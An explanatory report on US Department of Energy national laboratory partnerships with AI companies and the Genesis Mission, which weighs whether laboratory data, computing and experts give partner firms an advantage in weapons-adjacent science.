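# National laboratory partnerships and government scientific data as an advantage for AI companies

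## The national laboratories and their agreements with AI companies

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories. The oldest grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Together, the 17 labs now cover particle physics, batteries, the power grid, genomics, fusion and nuclear weapons. Contractors run all but one of them for the government. The labs have 40,000 scientists and engineers, according to Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026).

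Three of the laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosive. Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers the other components that turn it into a weapon. All three also do a lot of open science on materials, climate, disease and computing, often in the same buildings and with the same people.

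Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and a growing number of other companies have made agreements with DOE or with individual laboratories. The announcements mostly describe the better tools the laboratories get. A separate question is whether the companies get something in return that strengthens their own models in the sciences close to weapons work and that rivals without an agreement cannot match.

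### What a company might gain

A company might want four things from a national laboratory: data, computing power, experts, and a place to test its models.

The laboratories have both archived and new data. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points to decades of archived scientific data, much of it raw or unstructured, and to simulations of nuclear reactions, ageing materials and weapons effects that produce new measurements. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) adds the laboratories' user facilities, large instruments that outside scientists can apply to use, and describes their data as available nowhere else in the world. DOE is currently working to digitise eight decades of nuclear research, so some of the most distinctive material cannot yet be used to train a model.

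The national laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers, including Venado at Los Alamos and El Capitan at Livermore. They built these machines mainly for simulation, but the machines can also train and run AI models.

Experts matter most where a company cannot judge its own product. Very few people can tell whether a chatbot's answer about weapons physics is wrong, harmless or dangerous, and most of them hold security clearances and work for the government or its contractors. Anthropic says it approached NNSA because this information is so sensitive that a private company has trouble assessing the risk alone.

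AI companies need a secure place to test their models as well as experts to test them, because the experts can put certain questions to a model only on a secure system. In biology, they need a supervised laboratory bench where people can try out a model's advice with safe materials. The Department of Energy also describes its newest programme, the Genesis Mission, as a "proving ground" for new AI.

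### Secret data and the science around it

The most sensitive nuclear information has its own legal category, Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified. Unlike most secrets, which an official must decide to classify, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it using a public library. The courts have not settled how far that principle reaches. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had based largely on open sources. The government won a temporary order blocking publication but later dropped the case, so no higher court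 ruled on it.

An AI company cannot buy Restricted Data or hire a retired weapons designer to write training examples and keep them on an ordinary company server. Anyone who handles such material needs a clearance and an approved system.

Around this core is a much larger body of weapons-adjacent science, meaning civilian or defence research that also bears on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Reactor physics is the standard example because, as Anthropic notes, the principles used to run a power station also apply to weapons. Other examples are the behaviour of metals under extreme pressure, the forensic tracing of nuclear material, and much of modern microbiology. A large share of this work is unclassified, and some of it is published in journals. A company could therefore gain an advantage by improving its models in these fields, even if no classified information leaked.

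### Where access could enter a model

The value of each kind of access depends on the stage of a model's development or use to which it applies. A large language model starts with pretraining, in which a computer uses an enormous body of general text and other data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished product. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, using either a much smaller set of data chosen for a purpose or tasks with rewards for good answers. In evaluation, testers measure what the model can do and what it will refuse to do. Inference is the ordinary use of the finished model to get answers.

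| Stage | Effect on the weights | What a national laboratory could contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Forms them | Scientific archives, simulation output, computing time |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts them | Curated datasets, problems with known answers, experts' corrections, computing time |
| Evaluation | None directly | Expert testers, test questions, secure systems, supervised bench work |
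| Inference | None | Skilled users, whose questions and complaints may or may not get back to the company |

The last row differs from the first two, though public discussion tends to blur them. Using a model does not change its weights, even if a thousand weapons scientists put questions to it for a year. The company learns something only if records of the questions, or the users' opinions of the answers, reach its staff, who then use them in later training. Evaluation also works indirectly, since a test result does not alter the model but can show the developer where it is weak or needs a safeguard.

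### Memoranda, research contracts and purchases

The word "agreement" covers documents of very different weight.

The least binding type of agreement is the memorandum of understanding (MOU), in which the parties state that they intend to cooperate. Usually no money, data or rights change hands until they sign a further agreement.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is the standard contract for joint research. Congress created it in 1986 and extended it to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. The contract sets out the programme of work and divides the rights to any resulting inventions. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and know-how but may not pay the company. The company may contribute all of these as well as money. The parties can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. If a laboratory ever agrees to let a company train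 AI models on its data, they will probably use a CRADA or a similar contract.

When a laboratory buys services from an AI company, it pays for accounts or computing time that its employees use. The vendor gains revenue and a reference client. The service contract determines what the vendor may do with the employees' inputs, including whether it may use them to improve its models.

Companies and officials do not always state what type of agreement they have signed. When OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their cooperation in January 2025, OpenAI called it an agreement and Los Alamos called it a partnership, but neither specified its legal form.

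### 2024 and 2025: tests, then tools

The earliest of these relationships began with concern about what the models might reveal. In April 2024 NNSA began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public that November. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a top secret environment. Amazon Web Services, which already hosted Claude, helped prepare it for government use. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company learned about its model. According to Anthropic, the two sides began designing safeguards together after a year of tests. On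 21 August 2025 the company announced the result, a classifier that identifies concerning nuclear conversations, and Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) the same day.

OpenAI's first project with Los Alamos was also an evaluation, this time in biology. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 10 July 2024. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, experts would carry out and troubleshoot a safe protocol of standard laboratory tasks, and the evaluation would measure how much more they completed, and how accurately, with help from GPT-4o, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. The tasks stood in for more dangerous ones. The relationship widened within months, according to a dated list from OpenAI. On 16 October, Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, the company's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

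On 30 January 2025 the emphasis moved from testing models to using them. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another o-series model on Venado, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories to share. Los Alamos added that it would move the machine to a secure, classified network. Most of the uses on OpenAI's list are civilian, covering disease, energy, the power grid and fundamental physics. The company also agreed to support the laboratories' nuclear security programme, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. It made this support conditional on a selective review of the uses and on safety consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances.

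Of the four stages, this arrangement falls under inference. The scientists query a model installed at the laboratory, and the announcement contains no promise that data will leave. Those cleared researchers are the only visible channel for information to return to the company, and that channel is narrow. Los Alamos also said that staff across the national laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, including the design of new materials and quantum algorithms. This use was outside the classified network and drew much less attention.

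Later in 2025, Anthropic opened the business version of Claude to all staff at Lawrence Livermore, after a pilot and a March event that introduced thousands of scientists to the technology. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that as many as 10,000 employees would have access, with climate science and supercomputing teams among the users. The service was for unclassified work, and a version for more sensitive unclassified data had to wait for accreditation under FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud software. The rollout was among the largest at any DOE site by headcount, but it gave Anthropic no stated right to the laboratory's data.

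Meanwhile, Congress and the White House had begun to make such arrangements a matter of policy. The 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, set aside $150 million for DOE to mobilise the laboratories and industry to build "transformational artificial intelligence models". The law gave NNSA a further $115 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank.

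### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Its preamble compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The order describes the government's scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection and sets out a plan to use them to train scientific foundation models (large general models for a field of science) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. DOE has since set the Mission a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

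The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, carries out the order within DOE, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Wright chose Gil to lead the work, according to the launch announcement carried by the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL). Gil's office is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, according to *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (2025), so Genesis builds on a budget and laboratories that he already oversaw.

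Its centre is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that is to bring together:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing able to train and run large models;
- AI agents and other frameworks for modelling and analysis;
- simulation and design software;
- foundation models for particular sciences;
- secure access to datasets, whether open, government-held, proprietary or synthetic;
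- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can help to run.

The order gave the Secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges, 90 days to list the available computers, 120 days to pick a first set of data and models, and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the Platform working on at least one challenge. Inside the laboratories, the Department of Energy has organised the work into five teams, which deal with data, infrastructure, models, the challenges, and partnerships with industry and universities.

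Section 5 of the order lists cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and user-facility partnerships as possible ways for companies to take part. It requires the Secretary to draw up standard contracts, including data-use and model-sharing agreements. Outsiders who want access must pass vetting and comply with classification, privacy and export rules.

The foundation models described in this text are models on the Platform. The text neither offers companies federal data for their own commercial models nor forbids that use, so the matter depends on contracts that the public mostly cannot see. DOE's own explanation of the Mission promises a new class of data "to train advanced AI models" but does not specify whose models.

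On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) listed the first 24 memoranda of understanding in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as chipmakers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, cloud and hardware suppliers such as Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Dell, and young companies that apply AI to science, such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI. Organisations were listed if they had an active project with DOE or a laboratory, or if they had expressed interest in response to a public request for information. Being on the list is therefore weak evidence of access. It can also be temporary, since Anthropic was missing from the partner list that DOE displayed in mid-2026.

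### 2026: from signatures to projects

DOE next formed a consortium to bring its partners together. *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Department of Energy, 9 February 2026) describes a single point of contact that matches members with one another, advertises funding, executes agreements and tracks results. The consortium's four working groups cover AI model development and validation, data standards, computing infrastructure, and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International operates for DOE, administers the consortium.

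Three days later, the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) listed the challenges. They include work on the power grid, particle accelerators, and digitising historic nuclear research to create a secure, searchable database. In March DOE offered $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.

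The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) accompanied a summit on 22 July at which DOE also presented its first 278 projects. The $5 billion is the sum of commitments by more than 15 federal agencies, over different periods and for different purposes, rather than the budget for those projects. According to the trade news site GovConWire, the Department of War expected its share to grow from a little over $200 million in fiscal 2026 to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, anchored by a biosecurity project at Livermore, and the National Science Foundation put $380 million into 20 automated laboratories. DOE's own spending had been more modest. Shortly before the July selections, IFP counted $320 million in awards for the Platform, most of it from DOE's ordinary annual budget.

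The White House list also added weapons-related challenges to the Mission. In one, NNSA and the Department of War are to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. In another, NNSA will use decades of its own data, its test facilities and its supercomputers to qualify new materials for the deterrent. A third applies AI to nuclear forensics, which traces nuclear material or the debris from a detonation back to its source. Several agencies will also combine genomic, clinical and environmental signals to detect and attribute biological threats. The announcement does not specify which companies, if any, will work on these challenges.

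According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. Although companies lead few projects, they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. All the teams are to receive access to the Platform, including AI models from industry partners, which makes the AI companies suppliers to the scientists who hold the data. Selection did not guarantee funding, because DOE reserved the right to withdraw during negotiations. On the same day, the Department of Energy (2026) reported that the consortium consisted of all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites and 41 other organisations, with over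 $800 million in pledged support, much of it in computing credits and access to models.

The Department of Energy announced further awards on 8 October. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger "Phase II" projects, worth $159 million together, and six smaller ones, and counts 297 projects in the first-year cohort. By then the department had begun to write "Super Intelligence" where its earlier releases had "AI". Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads the construction of a digital replica of its SPARC fusion device. The University of Washington leads work on enzyme design. A team under the University of California San Diego plans to enlarge the database of known RNA structures fivefold, specifically to train AI models. These new data need not favour any one developer, because all of them can train on the database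 if the team publishes it.

The executive order required the Secretary to send the President a first annual report by 24 November 2026, including the state of the Platform, the scientific results, and the scope and outcomes of the partnerships with companies. That report would be the most useful single document on what the partners have received, but DOE does not appear to have published one as of early December. On the order's anniversary it issued a fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), whose headline figures measure activity: 297 projects at 369 institutions, 33 challenges, 20 participating agencies, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from consortium partners, and one new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Some in the research community have not welcomed the expansion. Four days before the fact sheet,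 in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

In a blog post that the chipmaker Nvidia published on 2 December, as summarised by EconoTimes, Gil said he did not expect the laboratories to build leading models of their own. Instead, they would adapt existing models with specialist knowledge and their own datasets. He estimated that, to keep costs down, about 75% of the tokens their staff use (the small units of text in which providers measure AI use) would have to come from open models, which anyone can download and modify. Under that plan, much of the fine-tuning on laboratory data would take place on copies that the laboratories control, and companies that sell closed models would have access to that data only under separate agreements.

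## Three views of what the access is worth

Some people believe that access will give the partner companies better models than their rivals can build. A more sceptical view, which few people have stated outright, is that very little from the laboratories will ever reach a commercial model. If the laboratories fine-tune open models on their own machines, as Gil expects, the AI companies may not gain much. Officials and the companies themselves talk mostly about what the public gains in safety and faster research.

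These views can overlap, since one project could speed up fusion research and also improve a company's model. They differ on how the company benefits and by how much.

### Access builds a lead

A lead, in the sense that matters here, means that a partner company's own models are better at weapons-adjacent science than its rivals' models because of the access. For that to happen, four things must all be true:

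1. The national laboratories hold data, expertise or equipment that rival companies cannot get.
2. Some of it reaches the partner company in a form that the company can use.
3. The company uses it to improve the models it sells or develops, and not only a copy that stays at the laboratory.
4. Rivals cannot make up the difference by other means, such as buying data, hiring experts or training a better general model.

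If any of these is false, the company may still benefit, but it will not have this kind of lead. Nobody seems to have argued for all four together. Officials have mostly discussed the value of the data, the companies have described what they learn from scientists, and critics have worried about what happens to everyone else.

The White House has made large claims about the data's value. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called high-quality scientific datasets a "national strategic asset", according to Hendrix (2025) in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*. In January 2026, Kratsios told a House subcommittee that the government has "extraordinary, valuable scientific data" and that pooling it could drive discovery, according to Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane*. At a budget hearing, he said that "none of this stuff works" without underlying data to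 train the models, according to the Office of Rep. Van Epps.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets*, from the commentary site LifeArchitect.ai, gives the boldest figure. It puts the data at 14,000 times the size of the training set for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, though the site estimated the size of that training set itself. Even if the ratio is right, volume is a poor guide to value, because a single simulation can fill a disk with data that a chatbot would learn little from.

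CSIS gives a better reason to think the data matter. Companies are approaching the limits of what they can collect from the internet or generate artificially, so good training material is becoming scarce. The laboratories can make more of it. An AI model helps design an experiment, a supercomputer runs it as a simulation, and the results become training data for a better model, which helps design the next experiment. The 2025 budget law uses the phrase "self-improving AI models" for this idea. CSIS also cites David Baker, a Nobel laureate known for AI-driven protein design, who said "It's not just the methods, it's the data" and credited much of his success to the quality of biology's databases.

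DOE expects the Mission to produce new training data. Babin (2025), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, told the House Science Committee, which he chairs, to expect the same. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, agreed, provided the Mission succeeds. They thought only federal researchers and "a small group of partners" would take part at first.

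Together, these claims suggest that a company's lead could grow. A company can learn from an archive once, but one inside a working loop would keep receiving fresh data that its rivals would not get. None of these writers goes that far, though, and the loop helps a company only if the results are used to train its own models as well as the government's.

The companies' own statements are the best support for this view on that point. When OpenAI signed its memorandum with DOE in December 2025, it described a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" at nine laboratories. More than 1,000 scientists tried its models on problems from their own fields, judged the answers and gave "structured feedback to inform future system development", according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). It added that progress on its science products depends on close work with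 experts, scientific infrastructure and testing in real research settings. It named fusion as a field where the laboratories bring "world-leading facilities, modeling tools, and data".

Anthropic described a similar exchange when it announced its own partnership under the Genesis Mission. It hopes to send engineers to build AI agents for DOE's priorities and software that connects Claude to scientific instruments. The company expects to learn from this how AI and human researchers can work together, and to "feed this back into the development of the AI tools they use". Here "they" are the researchers, and the tools could be ones that Anthropic builds only for DOE. OpenAI's phrase "future system development" is broader because it isn't limited to tools the researchers use.

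Feedback matters to the argument because a company can benefit from it without anyone exporting a dataset. If a plasma physicist explains why a model's fusion calculation went wrong, the company could use the explanation to write better training problems or find a weakness it had missed, even if the explanation contains nothing secret. Rivals can hire plasma physicists too, but few could gather a thousand laboratory scientists who are working on real problems.

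The companies could also gain computing power. According to a hearing summary by Nimitz Tech (2025), Gil told the House Science Committee on 10 December 2025 that industry might help build computers at the laboratories in exchange for shared use, which would serve both public and private aims. An AI company with access to such a machine could presumably train its own models on it, if the contract allowed.

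Some people who expect the partners to benefit see this as a danger. Soon after DOE promoted the Mission in November 2025, Teknium, of the small US developer Nous Research, asked whether it was "just a subsidy for big labs", meaning the large AI companies. VentureBeat's *What enterprises should know about the White House's new AI Manhattan Project* linked the remark to the high costs of companies such as OpenAI, which federal computers and data might reduce, depending on who gets access. Mondaq's *Genesis Mission*, a legal commentary, predicted a "competitive divide" that would favour companies in energy, manufacturing and materials that can join early and securely. It also predicted that the Platform's standards would influence how private AI developers build and validate their models.

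Cole Donovan, who used to work in the White House science office, is harsher. His *OSTP Vision for Science is a ‘Golden Age’ for Corporations* (2026) accuses the administration of seeking a "mass reallocation of resources" away from universities and towards its supporters, particularly large AI firms and cloud companies. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* warns of gaps in data rules and of research capability concentrating in private hands. CSIS worries that sensitive data will spread to companies with uneven defences. A foreign intelligence service could then steal valuable material from a company without breaking into a weapons laboratory.

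These criticisms support the four-step argument less than they seem to, because Donovan writes about research money and Teknium about a subsidy. Cheap computing and government contracts could entrench the largest companies even if their models learned nothing new about nuclear physics. That would be a commercial advantage, and perhaps an unfair one, but rivals' models might still be as good in the sciences close to weapons work.

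### Access adds little to the companies' models

The opposite view has to be assembled from three arguments, about secrecy, the number of partners and the general pace of AI progress, because no prominent figure appears to have defended it as a whole. Only the secrecy argument has a clear official source.

That source is Gil, whom Representative George Whitesides asked at the December 2025 hearing how DOE would stop people from using AI models to reconstruct sensitive training data. The concern is real, since a trained model can reproduce parts of its training data and anyone who holds the weights can probe them for as long as they like. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, Gil answered that "models represent data" and that DOE would treat them accordingly. DOE could share a model trained only on public science, but it could not give a private company a model trained on classified information.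 He also said that the Mission would use many specialised models instead of one general system, partly to keep sensitive information from spreading between fields.

When a weapons laboratory fine-tunes a company's model on classified data, the new weights become as secret as the data. The company still owns the original model but cannot take back the improved version. Whitesides asked whether companies could export model weights, and Gil replied that this would depend on classification and that DOE would not share sensitive or proprietary models. FedScoop reported that Gil also said some models on the Platform would have open weights, which rivals could presumably download as easily as partners.

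Gil said these things to reassure Congress about security, and he did not claim that companies gain nothing. His rule is strictest for classified information, while much weapons-adjacent science is unclassified. But a place in the Mission does not guarantee access even to unclassified data. Federal News Network's *Genesis Mission won’t eliminate data boundaries* (2026), a commentary on the order, says, "Expanded access, however, does not mean unrestricted access." Responding to a viral post which asserted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already received petabytes of laboratory data, VentureBeat found no public document that gave private companies such blanket access.

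VentureBeat also pointed out that some of the laboratories' data are already public, through DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information and other archives. A rival can train on those without an agreement. Since classified data cannot leave the laboratories, any lead from data would have to come from material that is neither public nor classified, such as unpublished measurements, simulation output and records under export control. The dispute therefore depends largely on the size and quality of this material, which neither side has measured.

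Much of it is also not ready for use. In November 2026, Gil said that preparing existing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The supply of new data may also shrink. *White House Orders AI for Science*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the order to mean that companies would help train models on proprietary federal datasets. But it noted that the administration had cut weather data collection, suspended some health data collection and closed several facilities that gathered or curated government data.

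No named source makes the argument from the number of partners, which is that if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all have access, none of them gains a lead over the others from it. At the December hearing, Representatives Bill Foster and April McClain Delaney urged Gil not to limit the Mission to a select group of companies, and he agreed. The consortium has since grown to about 70 organisations. Meta, which competes with all five developers, announced in July 2026 that its models were powering some of the first Genesis projects, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

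Even with broad membership, the partners as a group could still gain an advantage over companies outside, including small developers like Nous Research and foreign ones that could not pass the vetting. Members may also get different levels of access. One might have a cleared team and a long-running project at Los Alamos, while another has only a seat in a working group.

The argument from general progress has no named proponent either. In this view, AI companies improve their models quickly through more spending on computing, better training methods and data from many sources. A partner might gain an edge in some branch of materials science from laboratory data, but a rival's next general model could overtake it within months.

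IFP comes closest to supporting this view. It judges that private companies lead in developing and applying AI for science, and often have more computing, talent and money than federal research. It credits industry with most of the progress so far in scientific AI models, and with more than $100 billion of investment in new data centres. It thinks DOE should recognise where to let start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs lead in automated laboratories, where robots run experiments that an AI system plans. It also expects many of the Mission's challenges to need bespoke models, because standard language models will not be enough. If so, laboratory data may be most useful outside the general products that OpenAI and its competitors sell.

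But IFP still seems to see value in the access. It lists unique datasets, instruments and unparalleled talent among DOE's strengths, and notes that consortium members receive access to data, expertise and infrastructure in return for their contributions. It also cautions against "simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry", which suggests that industry has a use for them. IFP mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which was trained on a public database with roots in a national laboratory.

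The argument from general progress is also weaker in the fields that matter most here. A company can improve at mathematics or programming with problems that a computer can check. In parts of nuclear science, the open literature is limited, few outsiders can check an answer, and the experiments need equipment that private firms do not own. Rivals may find it harder to overcome those obstacles with money alone.

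### The gain is mainly public

Government officials and the companies describe the partnerships chiefly as a public good. The claimed benefits are safer AI models and faster science.

Anthropic's main example of a safety benefit is the nuclear risk classifier it developed with NNSA. OpenAI makes a similar case for its biology evaluations with Los Alamos, which it says are meant to measure a model's effects more realistically than written tests can. Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that the government could also learn how to oversee AI-enabled science by running it itself. They say this matters in biology, where several promised federal biosafety rules were still unfinished at the end of 2025.

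A more ambitious argument is that the partnerships will speed up science. Kratsios told Congress that research that used to take years could take "months, weeks or even days". The Department of Energy said in written testimony to the House in December 2025 that the Mission would "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research. Gil warned the committee that moving too slowly was the main way to fail. An adversary that equipped its scientists first, he said, "won't be 10% better, they'll be 1,000x better". The number is rhetorical, but the worry about moving too slowly explains why DOE would rather use the companies' models now than wait to build its own.

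The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado* (2025) likewise describes the purpose of the classified deployment at Los Alamos as accelerating national security research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model then in use as o3. CSIS suggests that the weapons laboratories could use AI in similar ways, such as running simulations that reveal a fault in the stockpile before it becomes serious and detecting cyber intrusions as they happen. In this view, the national laboratory is a customer with unusually important work, and the company is a supplier.

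The flow of resources fits that description. In October 2026, eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. IFP considers this the right direction because public science would otherwise fall further behind industry.

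Large contributions can also support the opposite conclusion. A company might spend $200 million to serve the public interest, advertise itself, win future customers or gain access that it expects to be worth more. The pledges alone do not show which. They do show that DOE needs its partners. Both chambers of Congress have rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion DOE office for AI and quantum computing, and a draft Senate bill recommends at most about $468 million for work related to the Mission. Asked about money, Gil told Wilkinson, "That's why partnerships are important." DOE may therefore find it harder to refuse a partner that asks for data or rights to results.

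Nearly everyone who argues that the public gains has something to gain from the argument. DOE is asking Congress for money, and the companies want customers and goodwill. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories in January 2025, it predicted "meaningful improvements in healthcare, energy, and other critical fields", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Its officials were in Washington that day to meet leaders from across the government, and one of them, Chris Lehane, said the company planned to pitch its ideas for economic growth to policymakers, according to The Washington Times (2025). Political standing is a private gain, and possibly a large one, but it doesn't make a company's models better at physics.

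Some critics doubt that the public gains on balance. Donovan argues that DOE is paying for the Mission by redirecting money from existing research, and reports that scientists now have to justify every project in terms of the Mission. At the December hearing, Representative Deborah Ross praised the Mission's potential but said cancelled and frozen energy projects conflicted with its aims. Because these objections concern what the government gives up elsewhere, a project could produce excellent science and still be a poor use of the money.

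The word "mainly" is also difficult to support, because public and private gains often come from the same work. A good nuclear classifier protects the public, and it may also let Anthropic release a more capable model with less risk. A scientist who corrects a chatbot gets a better answer and may also improve the product the company sells next year. Showing that the public gets the larger share would require measuring both gains.

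### The facts in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact:

- **What can leave a classified computer?** If prompts, answers and altered weights all stay inside, the company learns only what its cleared staff can lawfully carry out in their heads. If sanitised feedback gets through, it could learn more.
- **Would the laboratories' data improve a general model?** They might instead help only specialised models for one field, which the government could keep or publish.
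- **Who supplies computing power to whom?** A company that trains its own models on federal machines gains something it would otherwise have to buy. A company that donates credits gives something up, at least at first.
- **What do the experts teach the companies?** Their advice could make a model more capable in science, or it could mainly help the company to recognise and refuse dangerous requests.
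- **Who gets in, and who owns the results?** A long list of partners counts for little if a few contracts contain exclusive rights. Equal terms and published data would leave little room for one company to lead.
- **How have companies without access performed?** If their models match the partners' in weapons-adjacent science, then either the access adds little or rivals can replace it. A persistent gap would support the case for a lead, provided that money, talent and general model quality do not explain it.

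## What can leave a classified computer: the Los Alamos deployment

Los Alamos is the most likely place for a partner company to learn from nuclear weapons secrets, if that is possible anywhere, because weapons scientists there use a classified supercomputer to ask an OpenAI model questions.

### The machine and the model

The supercomputer, Venado, opened in April 2024. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it contains 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with a graphics processor of the kind used to run AI models. It also has 920 chips with only ordinary processors. In August 2025 Venado ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers, though it is small compared with the clusters AI companies use for training.

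Scientists used Venado in its first year for open research on materials, disease and the power grid. The laboratory had always planned to move it to a classified network afterwards. The move was under way by 15 May 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), and complete by 28 August. Keating (2026), who visited in January for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, dates the move to August. According to Keating, it cut off a number of research projects, and this is one big reason Los Alamos is getting two more machines, Mission for weapons work and Vision for open science. In July 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

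OpenAI's January 2025 plan did not specify which o-series model Venado would get, as Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) also reported. The laboratory received o3, which was newer than o1. According to Vox, OpenAI representatives brought the model's weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos mentioned the delivery in its own announcements. Still, delivering the weights by hand makes sense because they are a large file that can be carried in, which keeps them off the internet. This also protects OpenAI, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying for it.

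Scientists at the three weapons laboratories use the model from their desktops much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Los Alamos said its planned uses of the machine included work on the ageing of plutonium and on guardrails against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, said the agency was already using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, design better experiments and run its facilities. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hopes AI will also help make weapon components cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture.

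Outsiders can't easily tell which model runs on Venado today. Los Alamos named o3 in August 2025, but NNSA (2025) mentioned only OpenAI's latest o-series models in its version of the same announcement. By early December 2026, Los Alamos had posted a story marking one year of the partnership, with a headline about increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado, which is DOE's new term for AI and doesn't identify a model. No public announcement appears to mention a successor to o3 or another company's model on the machine. If o3 is still the only one, the weapons scientists are using a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Replacing it would require someone to carry in new weights, but would not require taking anything off the classified computer.

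Other companies have models on classified networks elsewhere. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others to let their AI systems onto its classified networks. OpenAI's rivals can probably learn whatever it learns about running a model on a classified network.

### Why using a model does not train it

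Vox reported that once Venado was on the classified network, the chatbot had access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. A model can process a document without learning from it, so this access does not by itself mean that OpenAI's model is learning nuclear secrets.

When a scientist types a question, the computer splits the text into tokens and uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process doesn't change the weights. The question remains only in temporary memory and in any log the laboratory keeps.

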